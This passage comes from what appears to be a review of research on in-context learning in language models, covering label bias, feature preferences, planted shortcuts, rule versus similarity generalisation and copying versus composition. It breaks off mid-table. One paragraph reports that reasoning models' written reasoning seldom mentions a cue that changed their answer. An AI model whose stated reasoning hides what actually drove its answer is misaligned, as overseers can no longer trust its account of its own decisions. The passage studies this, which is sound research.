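Since an accuracy of 50% does not reveal this failure, Guo and Yuan looked at the log-odds of the two label words. They flagged conditions where the absolute value was above 3, which means the model gave one word more than about twenty times the probability of the other. This caught 84.7% of the collapsed conditions, and 92.5% of the flagged conditions had collapsed. They also tested two calibration methods on 45 collapsed conditions. The method of Zhao and colleagues repaired 16. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average log-odds over the test queries, balanced the answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the log-odds carried no information about the query, so no shift could restore accuracy.

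### When every demonstration has the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied prompts in which all eight demonstrations have the same label. In the main task, the model had to answer "dog" or "cat" after a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks". The test queries described dogs, and the model was correct if it gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

When all eight labels were "cat", accuracy was 12% in Llama-3.2-3B and at most 1% in the five other base models, which had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. With balanced labels, accuracy was 51–86%, but four of the six models scored only 51–60%, with wide variation between runs, so their baseline for this comparison is weak. Qwen3-8B showed the clearest drop, from 86% with balanced labels to 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight. Liu found similar drops with sentiment, temperature and size, and in a task with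 four animals.

A single exception, labelled "dog", raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it was the last demonstration, but had no effect when it was the first.

Liu then replaced the labels with nonsense words. When every label was "foo", the four models tested gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels varied among "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models gave those five words a combined probability of 42–67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Copying one repeated word can't explain the second result. Liu concludes that the models treat the words in the label position as a complete list of possible answers.

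Another of Liu's experiments shows that models are not always limited to the labels in their demonstrations. In the task with four animals, the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish" as labels. Pythia-1B gave "dog" a probability of 3.5%, but Llama-3.2-1B gave it 35% and Qwen3-8B gave it 41%. These last two models could often supply a label missing from the demonstrations when the other labels made the task clear.

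Calibration also works better than Liu suggests. On the dog and cat task, it raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 0% to 60%, and Liu describes the remaining 40 points as an effect that calibration can't remove. But the same model scored only 56% with balanced labels, so calibration recovered the whole drop. On a negation task, accuracy stayed at 0% even after calibration.

### Is the right answer computed and then overridden?

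Liu looked for the cause inside Pythia-1B using activation patching. Liu ran the model on the same query twice, once after balanced demonstrations and once after eight "cat" labels, and copied the output of selected attention layers from the first run into the second. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text. If the answer changes, the selected layers carry information that affects it.

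Patching three of the sixteen layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 seen with the balanced prompt. Patching four individual attention heads (separate units within these layers) recovered 88% of the difference. Switching off the heads that contributed most to "cat" did not restore the probability of "dog", so the effect doesn't depend on any of them alone.

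These experiments show where the model processes the two prompts differently. The claim that it first finds the right answer is based on a second method, the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activity into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, "dog" was more probable than "cat" on nearly all queries in layers 9 to 11 with either prompt. By layer 14, accuracy had fallen to 0% with the prompt that used identical labels.

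There are two reasons for caution. Accuracy also fell to 49% after balanced labels, so the later layers often discard "dog" even without identical labels. These queries also all described dogs, so a general bias towards the word "dog" in the middle layers would produce the same result. Testing queries about cats in the same way would distinguish between the two explanations.

### What this means for the Bayesian account

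Liu argues that the results are inconsistent with the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues. The identical labels do not show this, since they are, as Liu acknowledges, strong evidence for a task with a constant answer. If some descriptions labelled "cat" are of dogs, each one favours the rule "always answer cat" over the rule "name the animal". With an error rate of one in ten, four such examples multiply the odds in favour of "always answer cat" by 9⁴, or 6,561. If all eight descriptions are of cats, both rules fit and the choice between them depends on the prior.

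Varied nonsense labels give a Bayesian learner information, contrary to the argument that they match no coherent concept and so the learner should ignore them and return to sensible answers. If the animal rule produces an unrelated word once in a thousand cases, eight such words have a probability of at most 1 in 10²⁴. A rule that picks at random from the five nonsense words gives the same labels a probability of about 1 in 390,000. A Bayesian learner that considers both rules should strongly favour the random rule. Xie and colleagues assume that the model already has the prompt's concept, so the result counts against their account only if the model has no concept of arbitrary labels. The result is also evidence that demonstrations teach a model which words can be answers, separately from how inputs map to them.

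The logit lens result doesn't settle the matter either, because Xie and colleagues describe the model's final predictions, not the order in which its layers compute them. A model could compute one rule's predictions in its middle layers and weigh that rule against others in later layers.

The effect of moving the single "dog" example is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Falck and colleagues explain that a Bayesian learner that treats the examples as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, must give the same answer in any order. A change from 0% to 100% rules out such a learner, but not a Bayesian learner that expects order to matter. Xie and colleagues also observed order effects in models trained on their artificial text.

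Most of this evidence comes from small base models. Liu found the same drop in two instruction-tuned models given plain text. With a chat template, the gap shrank to 18 points in one and reversed in the other.

### A checklist of controls

- Use equal numbers of each label, and several random orders in which each label comes last equally often.
- Repeat every prompt with the two label words exchanged. Average the log-odds for each class over both versions before choosing an answer, which cancels a constant preference for one word.
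- Keep the template and the position of the demonstrations fixed, with the demonstrations before the query.
- Report how often the model gives each label on each kind of disambiguating example, along with the difference in average log-odds between them.
- Include examples on which the features agree, to detect a model that always gives the same answer.
- Report results with and without calibration, and check that the reference input is neutral about both features.
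- Do not choose an order or a template by its accuracy on one of the competing features.

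## Which features of a text models prefer

In January 2023, Si and colleagues ran their test on two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. The table shows h1-accuracy as a percentage, where h1 is the dataset's standard label.

| Standard label | Rival feature | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (film and restaurant reviews) | Final punctuation | 98.3 | 99.1 |
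| | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| | Contains "food" or "nice" | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| | Words in capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| | Film or restaurant | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Toxicity (online comments) | Gender or sexuality mentioned | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| | Race mentioned | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| | Religion mentioned | 51.4 | 42.0 |
| | Length | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| | Words in capitals | 32.4 | 48.8 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | Genre | 11.5 | 65.9 |
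| | Length | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| | Negation | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Yes/no answer (BoolQ) | Question word | 39.8 | 79.7 |
| | Word overlap | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| | Contains "same as" | 34.0 | 68.0 |
| | Passage length | 37.8 | 74.6 |

When sentiment competed with punctuation, length, capitals or a single word, both models followed sentiment at least 92% of the time. When it competed with topic, in the film and restaurant prompt, the instruction-tuned model still followed sentiment on 92.4% of the reviews, but the base model did so on only 56.1%, which is close to a tie. The base model therefore preferred sentiment to surface features, but not clearly to topic, which also concerns the content of the review.

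### Sentence pairs and toxic comments

On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the base model's answers matched the genre (government documents or fiction) 87.9% of the time, compared with 28.7% for the instruction-tuned model. Their answers matched word overlap 69.5% and 39.2% of the time, respectively. BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, showed a similar but weaker contrast. The base model leaned towards every rival feature, while the instruction-tuned model leaned towards the correct answer.

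Si and colleagues describe the base model as preferring shallow features on these two datasets. That description fits word overlap, but genre is not shallow in the same sense, because a government report differs from a novel in subject as well as style. Genre accounts for most of the effect on MultiNLI. The base model followed the rival feature 68.1% of the time on average over five comparisons, but 54.6% without the two that involved genre. The comparison with length was almost a tie, and the base model preferred entailment to negation.

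The base model may also have been unable to recognise entailment reliably. Even when half the demonstrations fitted only the standard label, its answers matched that label on average 51–54% of the time for entailment, toxicity and BoolQ. The capability check described earlier would help settle this.

Neither model showed a clear preference on the toxicity data. The base model leaned somewhat towards length and capitals, and the instruction-tuned one towards religion, but each figure is based on only three sets of demonstrations. Si and colleagues warn that the near-ties between toxicity and the groups a comment mentions don't show that a model is fair to those groups, and they recommend testing any model before using it.

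### Main auxiliary or first auxiliary

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, applied the same design to grammar. One task used the two question rules from the debate about how children learn grammar. Its eight demonstrations fitted both "move the main auxiliary" and "move the first auxiliary", where an auxiliary is a helping verb such as "has". An invented sentence that separates the rules is:

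```
The nurse who has met the pilot hasn't called the doctor.
```

The main-auxiliary rule gives "Hasn't the nurse who has met the pilot called the doctor?", and the first-auxiliary rule gives the ungrammatical "Has the nurse who met the pilot hasn't called the doctor?"

Mueller and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families on 100 sentences of this kind, and counted an answer as correct if its first word was the right auxiliary. They also used 100 sentences on which the two rules agree, to check that each model had learned the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-001, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, did poorly even on those. The other eight models did well on them but varied widely on the sentences on which the rules disagree. GPT-4 and code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model trained on a lot of source code, did best. Both reached 97% when the demonstrations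 included reasoning written as Python code.

Most of the errors did not come from the first-auxiliary rule. The models tended to move whichever auxiliary was affirmative, which is a third rule:

| Rule | "…who has met… hasn't called…" | "…who hasn't met… has called…" |
|---|---|---|
| Move the main auxiliary | Hasn't | Has |
| Move the first auxiliary | Has | Hasn't |
| Move the affirmative auxiliary | Has | Has |

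A model that follows the affirmative rule would score 50% on a balanced set of such sentences. The demonstrations did not support this rule, because half of their verbs were negative. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because affirmative forms are probably more common than negative ones, especially at the start of a question.

In a second task, models had to change past-tense verbs to the present tense. The nouns in each demonstration were either all singular or all plural, so the verb could be agreeing with either its subject or the nearest noun. In "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras", the subject rule gives "entertains" and the nearest-noun rule gives "entertain". The models followed the subject rule more often than not, and most of their errors came from following the nearest-noun rule.

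### Code in the training data

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the differences between models come from the amount of source code in their pretraining data. They estimate that code made up about 20% of the data for code-davinci-002 and CodeLlama, but 4–5% for Llama 2 and PaLM. Programs contain nested structures and refer back to things defined much earlier, so learning to predict them may help a model represent the structure of sentences. Size did not explain the differences. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, did better than PaLM, with 540 billion, and CodeLlama, with 34 billion, did better than Llama 2 on questions and about as well on tense.

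These comparisons can't isolate the effect of code. CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, so it had more training as well as more code. Mueller and colleagues also used an instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama, but not of Llama 2, and compressed Llama 2 to fit on one graphics processor. The amounts of training data for the OpenAI models are estimates.

For *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models with 374 million parameters from scratch on mixtures of English text and code, using five random seeds for each mixture. In one series, code replaced up to 90% of the text while the total stayed at 132 billion tokens. In another, they kept all the text and added code until it made up half the data, and compared these models with ones given the same amount of extra text.

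More code improved arithmetic and tasks with formally structured output, such as translating a sentence into a logical notation, but it could harm performance on tasks that depend on syntax, word forms or knowledge of the world. Petty and colleagues used far smaller models and tested them after fine-tuning or without demonstrations, so their results do not refute the earlier finding. The results do mean that code has no general benefit for grammar. Testing its effect on in-context learning still requires an experiment in which only the amount of code changes.

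In Si and colleagues' results, the instruction-tuned model text-davinci-002 followed entailment, while the base model followed genre. Training on code may have contributed to this difference. According to Mueller and colleagues, text-davinci-002 is code-davinci-002 with instruction tuning added, so it had seen much more code than the base model. However, code gave no consistent advantage when Mueller and colleagues tested natural language inference, so it is not an obvious explanation.

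### Human feedback

Another GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It did at least as well as the other GPT-3.5 models on sentences like the demonstrations, but consistently worse on the disambiguating sentences than models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, such as text-davinci-002. Mueller and colleagues call this finding preliminary. It rests largely on one model whose training OpenAI has not fully described, and testing it properly would require versions that differ only in whether they had this reinforcement learning.

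The results on AmbiBench were different. The best models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, although Tamkin and colleagues found that training with human feedback data helped only at the largest size and lowered accuracy in curie, a smaller GPT-3 model. AmbiBench's examples gradually rule out one of the features, whereas the demonstrations in the grammar test never do, so a model could respond well to such evidence and still have a poor default without it.

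### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting puts intermediate reasoning steps before the answer in each demonstration, so that the model writes similar steps for the query. Mueller and colleagues tried steps in ordinary English and in Python, both naming the parts of the sentence. On questions, the steps tended to raise accuracy on sentences like the demonstrations but not on the disambiguating ones, although GPT-4 and code-davinci-002 seemed to benefit from Python. On tense, English steps lowered accuracy on both kinds of sentence, while Python steps lowered it only on the disambiguating ones.

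The benefit for code-davinci-002 depended partly on familiar grammatical terms. When Mueller and colleagues replaced variable names such as "main_subject" with nonsense words, its accuracy fell from 97% to 76%, while GPT-4's fell only from 97% to 96%.

They also tested natural language inference with HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs built to expose simple heuristics. For example, "The actor was paid by the doctor" contains every word of "The actor paid the doctor" but does not imply it. In every pair, such a heuristic predicts that the second sentence follows from the first, which is true for half of the pairs. A model that relies on the heuristics should score 100% on that half and 0% on the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the ten models, first without and then with reasoning in English.

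| Model | Follows: without | Follows: with | Doesn't follow: without | Doesn't follow: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 56 | 99 | 82 | 2 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 | 97 | 81 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 97 | 64 | 58 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 100 | 39 | 46 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 68 | 69 | 79 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make models rely more on the heuristics. The results for code-davinci-002 fit this, but those for CodeLlama show the opposite. The scores of text-davinci-001 have a simpler explanation, because a model that always answers "yes" would get 100% where "yes" is correct and 0% where "no" is correct. These totals can't distinguish this label bias from a heuristic.

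The results for each heuristic show that some models were not simply answering "yes" every time. Without reasoning, GPT-4 rejected 94% of the false pairs that only shared words, but only about half of those in which the second sentence was an unbroken part of the first, as in "The actor near the doctor danced" and "The doctor danced". All ten models rejected at least 78% of the pairs that only shared words. Word overlap was therefore not what misled them most, in contrast to base GPT-3 in Si and colleagues' test, where the demonstrations made overlap a perfect predictor of the label.

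### Shortcuts planted in the demonstrations

Si and colleagues mostly used features that reviews already have. Other researchers add a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in the demonstrations but fails on other data. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, inserted a word or a neutral sentence into the demonstrations with one of the labels. With invented reviews, the prompt looks like this:

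```
Review: A superb lead. This is a shortcut.         Sentiment: positive
Review: The plot made no sense.                    Sentiment: negative
Review: I left after an hour. This is a shortcut.  Sentiment:
```

A model answers "negative" if it follows sentiment and "positive" if it follows the added sentence. Unlike the 0 and 1 in Si and colleagues' prompts, the label words here name the intended task, so they hint directly at using sentiment rather than the shortcut.

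Tang and colleagues tested two GPT-2 models and four of Meta's open OPT models with four demonstrations. Accuracy fell in every case where a model could do the task. With the added sentence, OPT-13B fell from 96% to 62% on a set of film reviews, and OPT-2.7B fell from 89% to 31% on product reviews. Adding the shortcut only to the demonstrations, or only to the test reviews, changed accuracy by a few points, so the large drops depended on the shortcut appearing in both.

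They also report that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Averaging their results for the OPT models over four datasets gives these drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Parameters | Added word | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The trend for the added word comes mostly from the largest model, and there is hardly any trend for the sentence. The comparison between the two GPT-2 models is also weak evidence, because the smaller one did no better than chance on the original reviews. In a separate task, the models had to extract a film director's name, and a marker around the name served as the shortcut. When the marker was a word, the drop was smaller for the largest OPT model (6.6 points) than for the smallest (15.6 points). These numbers only partly support the claim that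 larger models are more prone to shortcuts, which later surveys repeat, including *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024).

With eight demonstrations, planting a shortcut in only one of them reduced accuracy more than planting it in four. Adding more demonstrations weakened the effect in most models. Writing style also worked as a shortcut, and accuracy fell noticeably when the examples with one label were in Shakespearean or biblical English.

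These drops seem to conflict with Si and colleagues' finding that 98–99% of answers matched sentiment rather than final punctuation. The kind of feature probably matters, because a sentence that is unrelated to the review and reappears word for word in the query is easier to match than an exclamation mark, which many reviews have anyway. The models also differed, and the OPT models were not instruction-tuned.

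Text length affects models differently from a planted sentence. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3. They gave each model sixteen demonstrations in which one class had the dataset's shortest texts and the other its longest. The models then did worse on test items whose length did not match their class in the demonstrations. The effect generally appeared with about eight demonstrations and usually grew with more. On HANS, a difference of about three words in average length was enough to produce it. They found no consistent effect of model size in OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

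Their main examples, HANS and a set of paraphrases with very similar wording, were designed to be difficult. In Si and colleagues' test, length had little influence when it competed with sentiment, but the base model relied on length and entailment about equally. Both results fit the idea that a shallow feature has more influence when the intended one is hard to detect, although neither study tested this directly.

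### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Si and colleagues' test on models released in 2025 or 2026. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), in its review of work on feature bias, still cites the 2023 result that GPT models prefer sentiment to individual words. The figures in the table at the start of this section come from two old models, and today's models may have quite different preferences.

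Chua and Evans (2025) ran the closest test of text models from 2025 in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* Their prompt began with easy multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option. These examples all fit both the rule "choose the correct answer" and the rule "choose the marked answer". In the final question, the square could mark a wrong option.

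They tested three reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering: DeepSeek-R1 and early reasoning versions of Qwen and Gemini. Across seven types of cue, including the square, these models generally switched to the suggested answer 10–30% of the time, whereas random variation alone changed 1–5% of answers. The models therefore usually kept their original answers, but a pattern in a few examples could still override them.

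When the square changed an answer, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned its influence in 25% of cases, the Gemini model's in 35% and the Qwen model's in 17%. The figure was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without this training. Experimenters who rely on the reasoning to identify which feature a model used would miss most of these cases, so they still need disambiguating examples.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on images with two cues that pointed to different answers. Five solved examples that all followed one cue hardly changed which cue the models used. Some images combined the amplitude of one picture's frequencies with the phase of another's. When asked to describe these examples and state the rule behind the answers, the models only ever described the object in the phase. The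 demonstrations failed here because the models did not detect the cue in the amplitude.

### Meaning or familiarity?

The models preferred sentiment to punctuation or length, but the other results did not consistently show a preference for semantic features. Toxicity and entailment also concern meaning, yet neither version of GPT-3 preferred toxicity, and the base model did not follow entailment. The base model also showed no clear preference between sentiment and topic, which are both semantic. In the grammar test, most errors came from a preference for affirmative verbs.

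Another possibility is that models prefer the tasks that appear most often in their training data. Sentiment analysis of film and restaurant reviews is one of the most common tasks in language processing, and reviews on the web often come with a rating. In the Bayesian account, a frequent task has a large prior whether or not it depends on meaning. Si and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that pretraining gives models a strong bias towards certain tasks, but they don't conclude how the individual preferences arise.

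Evidence from outside research on feature bias supports this explanation. Song and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 decoded ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places. It scored at least 50% for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% for all the others, although the procedure is the same for every shift. The preference for affirmative auxiliaries could have a similar cause.

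Familiarity does not fully explain the preferences either. Detecting toxic comments is a standard task, and MultiNLI and BoolQ are widely used datasets, yet the base model did not follow their labels. Ordinary web text may contain few labelled examples of these tasks, while instruction tuning contains many. That would explain why the two models differ on sentence pairs, but not why neither shows a preference on toxicity. Models also tend to do well on familiar tasks, so a preference that seems to come from familiarity may come from how easily the model detects the feature.

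A better test would pit punctuation against a semantic feature that the model can use but that is not a standard task, such as whether a reviewer visited the restaurant alone. If models favour meaning in general, they should choose this feature over punctuation about as often as they choose sentiment over punctuation. If they favour familiar tasks, they should choose it less often. AmbiBench can't answer this question because Tamkin and colleagues left out features such as capitals and full stops, which they thought might be much easier for people than for models.

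## Rule, similarity or copying

The tests so far measure which feature a model prefers, but not how it uses the features it detects. A model that labels reviews by sentiment may ignore everything else in them. Or it may compare each new review with all the demonstrations, on topic and wording as well as sentiment, and give it the label of the most similar ones. Dasgupta and colleagues call the first strategy rule-based generalisation, or deciding by the smallest set of features that explains the examples. They call the second exemplar-based generalisation, or deciding by overall similarity to the examples. They treat the two as ends of a scale, since a learner can use any number of features.

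Which strategy works better depends on the data. A rule carries over to combinations of features that the learner has never seen, and it ignores features that match the labels only by chance. But a single rule gets rare groups wrong if they follow a pattern of their own, while a learner that relies on similarity can treat those groups separately.

### The partial exposure test

The film and restaurant prompt can't show which of the two strategies a model uses. A positive restaurant review shares its sentiment with one group of demonstrations and its topic with the other, so neither a rule nor overall similarity determines the label unless the learner already favours one feature. The partial exposure test adds a third kind of demonstration. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) applied it to small transformers and to language models in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored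 in context vs weights*. The table shows the four combinations in their version, which uses colours and shapes, and in the earlier reviews.

| Combination | Object | Label | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | Red triangle | hib | Negative, restaurant | 0 |
| AW | Red square | hib | Negative, film | 0 |
| BW | Blue square | fep | Positive, film | 1 |
| BX | Blue triangle | ? | Positive, restaurant | ? |

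The learner sees a red triangle and a red square labelled "hib" and a blue square labelled "fep", and must then label a blue triangle. Only colour explains the labels, because squares appear with both. A learner that follows the colour rule calls the blue triangle "fep". A learner that counts shared features is equally likely to answer "hib" or "fep", because the blue triangle shares one feature with the red triangle, one with the blue square and none with the red square.

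The demonstrations label only three of the four combinations, so they still fit two labellings. Either everything blue is "fep", or only blue squares are. A model that follows the second labelling always answers "hib" for the unlabelled combination. That labelling depends on both features, so it doesn't count as rule-based here. The share of "fep" answers distinguishes it from similarity as well.

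A model that simply likes colour would also answer "fep". Chan and colleagues therefore ran a control without the red square, in which colour and shape predict the label equally well. The red square has nothing in common with the blue triangle, so adding it should not affect a learner that goes by similarity. It should affect one that looks for a rule, because it shows that shape doesn't decide the label. The measure of rule use is the difference:

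rule use = P(answer by the predictive feature, with AW) − P(same answer, without AW)

If a model chose colour 65% of the time in the control and 80% with the red square added (invented figures), its rule use would be 0.15. A model that already chose colour every time in the control could not score above 0, so the test also needs a version in which shape is the predictive feature. Chan and colleagues ran both versions.

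### Small transformers and language models

The small transformers had twelve layers and learned from artificial data. Each input joined two vectors, one for each feature. To test learning in the weights, Chan and colleagues trained the models on AX, AW and BW with fixed labels. These models then always gave BX the same label as BW, as the rule predicts.

To test learning in context, they first trained the models on short prompts with new inputs and labels each time, where the query always belonged to a class in the prompt. Both strategies solve such prompts, so this training favoured neither. Given AX, AW and BW in context, the models split their answers evenly between the two labels, as similarity predicts. The models didn't choose a third label that was also available, so they weren't guessing at random.

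Changing the training data made these models more rule-based, but adding layers, attention heads or classes did not. When Chan and colleagues trained a model on partial exposure prompts in which BX always had the same label as BW, it applied the rule every time to new inputs. The training prompts had the same form as the test prompts, so the result shows that the bias can change, but not that training on ordinary text would change it.

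The experiments on language models could test only in-context learning, because testing learning in the weights would have meant retraining the models on controlled data. A 70-billion-parameter model was partly rule-based, whether colour or shape was the predictive feature. A 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and a 1-billion-parameter model gave almost exactly the answers expected from generalising by similarity.

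The prompts may understate rule use. In the example that Chan and colleagues give, each of the three descriptions appears six times, so "hib" is the label twice as often as "fep", while the labels are balanced in the control. A model with majority-label bias would tend to answer "hib", which is wrong under the rule, so a small model that is weakly rule-based could look purely exemplar-based. Chan and colleagues avoided this in the artificial data by showing BW twice as often as the others.

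Unlike people, the largest model preferred colour to shape in the control. However, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) found a moderate overall preference for shape when they gave similar tests to versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*. When they described the objects in words, the models tended to favour whichever feature came first. English usually puts colour before shape, but word order may not explain the largest model's preference for colour, because Chan and colleagues saw the same pattern in four phrasings, two of which named the shape first.

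### Does learning in the weights always produce rules?

Other experiments don't support a general link between learning in weights and generalizing by rules. Dasgupta and colleagues trained neural networks to classify points in a plane. The networks fell between a purely rule-based learner and a purely similarity-based one, and larger networks relied more on similarity.

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, found signs that GPT-J, an open language model, generalizes by similarity. They gave it invented adjectives and measured whether it preferred a noun in "-ity" or "-ness". They then fitted a rule-based and a similarity-based model to the same training text and compared their choices with GPT-J's. The two models matched GPT-J equally well on adjectives with regular endings such as "-able". On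 adjectives in "-ous", which take either suffix, the similarity model agreed with GPT-J on 70% of words and the best rule model on 66%. On adjectives in "-ive", the figures were 69% and 66%, and that gap was not statistically significant.

The contrast can also be reversed, with in-context learning generalising where learning through the weights only memorises. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) uses a task in which an animal's colour sets one coordinate of its location and its species sets the other. The learner sees nine of 25 combinations and must place the other sixteen. A network that learned the task only through its weights memorised the nine and failed on the rest. A network first trained on many tasks with this structure could place the unseen combinations in context. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also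 did well from nine examples, without special training.

The learner has to ignore one feature in the partial exposure test but combine two in the task with animals, where the correct location may not appear in the examples.

### Copying the nearest example or combining the definitions

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test for this second ability. Each prompt defines endings for four words, shows three of the four possible combinations and asks for the missing one. A shortened version, with different invented words, looks like this:

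```
small tib = tib-ak
big lorn = lorn-es
one mip = mip-ul
many drav = drav-on
small one frep = frep-ak-ul
small many kiv = kiv-ak-on
big one sarn = sarn-es-ul
big many pell =
```

The definitions give "-es" for "big" and "-on" for "many", so the correct answer is "pell-es-on". Yang and colleagues treat "big one sarn", which shares the first requested word, as the closest example. Copying its endings gives "pell-es-ul". No line contains "-es-on", so a model can't get the correct form by copying a whole pair of endings. The actual prompts contain two examples of each kind in random order, and the endings change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't have memorised them.

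The main measure compares the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied form) / [p(copied form) + p(correct form)]

Yang and colleagues tested 17 models. Six mostly preferred the copied form, with a P(copy) of at least 0.70. Eight had a P(copy) of 0.30 or below, and three fell in between. The table gives P(copy) by model family, with parameter counts in brackets.

| Family | P(copy), from the smallest model to the largest |
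|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.91 (410M), 0.75 (1.4B), 0.73 (2.8B), 0.83 (6.9B), 0.80 (12B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 (0.5B), 0.49 (1.5B), 0.10 (3B), 0.02 (7B) |
| Qwen3 | 0.50 (0.6B), 0.09 (1.7B), 0.01 (4B), 0.00 (8B) |
| OLMo-2 | 0.58 (1B), 0.21 (7B), 0.16 (13B) |
| Gemma-3 | 0.09 (4B) |

Model size does not explain the split between families. The largest Pythia model mostly copied, while a Qwen3 model with about a seventh as many parameters mostly combined. But within the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families, P(copy) fell with each increase in model size.

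A model can have a high P(copy) without usually writing the copied form, because the measure leaves out all other answers. When Pythia-410M wrote its own answer, it gave the copied form on only 13% of prompts and another combination from the examples on 30%. On 56% it stopped after one ending. The six models in the copying group wrote the correct form on at most 5% of prompts, and the eight in the combining group did so on 30–93%.

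Yang and colleagues tested which part of the prompt determined the answer by blocking attention from the answer position to selected words and measuring the change in the log-odds of the correct form over the copied one. Blocking the conflicting ending ("-ul" in the example above) raised Pythia-2.8B's log-odds from −2.1 to +2.6, which switched its answer to the correct form. Blocking the requested value ("many" in the query) lowered Qwen3-8B's log-odds from +8.9 to −1.5, which switched its answer to the copied form. Blocking unrelated lines had little effect.

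The copying models could use the query to select a combination that was already in the examples, but could rarely build a new one. When Yang and colleagues used activation patching to swap the requested value for the other one, the Pythia models wrote the newly requested form on 59–69% of prompts if the examples already contained that combination, and on at most 8% if they didn't.

Models also match queries to examples when the words are real. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used symbols to mark simple tasks, such as giving the opposites of two words or swapping their order. The query had both symbols and required both tasks. The prompt included examples of each simple task and of the combination. In most of the twelve models, accuracy fell as the number of simple examples rose. With more examples of opposites, the models more often gave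 the opposites and left out the swap.

### When combining appears during training

Yang and colleagues used published snapshots of open models to trace when the behaviour changes. For OLMo-2-7B, the order was as follows.

| Training tokens | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | Begins its answer with the new invented word on 85% of prompts |
| 76 billion | Gives the right ending for a single word of the first kind, such as "big", on 70% |
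| 224 billion | Writes combinations that the examples contain on 50% |
| 338 billion | Gives the right ending for a single word of the second kind, such as "many", on 70% |
| 336–630 billion | The requested value comes to affect the answer more than the conflicting ending |
| About 1.5 trillion | Ranks the correct form first of four more often than chance (25%) |
| About 3.6 trillion | Writes the missing form on 15% |

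Except for the change of control, these dates come from curves fitted to the results. On a second set of prompts, accuracy rose above chance at about 1.8 trillion tokens. The last stage is incomplete, since the released model still writes the missing form on only 30% of prompts.

For well over half a trillion tokens, the query had more influence than the conflicting example, but the model still ranked the correct form first less often than chance. Accuracy alone would not have shown this change. The model could also handle each ending separately long before it could combine them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports the same general order in four model families, where combined tasks mostly emerged after their component tasks.

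The order is less clear in some other models. Yang and colleagues followed 17 training runs, seven of which ended with accuracy above chance. OLMo-3-7B and a model called Comma showed the same sequence as OLMo-2-7B. In OLMo-2-13B the balance changed direction three times, and in an older OLMo model it settled only after accuracy had passed chance. When the prompts used short codes in place of word endings, control changed in OLMo-2-7B at about the same time as accuracy rose.

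A single date can also make progress look steadier than it was. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on their arithmetic test collapsed and recovered between neighbouring snapshots, and they saw similar jumps on other tasks. Averaging the weights of five snapshots reduced the jumps but did not remove them. On a letter-counting task in which all the demonstrations had the same answer, OLMo3-7B's accuracy stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. In Yang and colleagues' test, the same model ranked the correct form first on 83% of prompts. These results suggest that a model can combine on one task and copy on another, although letter counting may be hard for a model of this size in any case.

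### Training that did and did not change the behaviour

Yang and colleagues next tried to get models that copy to combine instead. They trained two small models, SmolLM2-1.7B and SmolLM2-360M, for about a billion more tokens under several conditions. The table shows how often each model wrote the missing form after this training. Where an entry has two figures, they come from two separate runs.

| Model | Change to ordinary training | Writes the missing form |
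|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | None | 1% |
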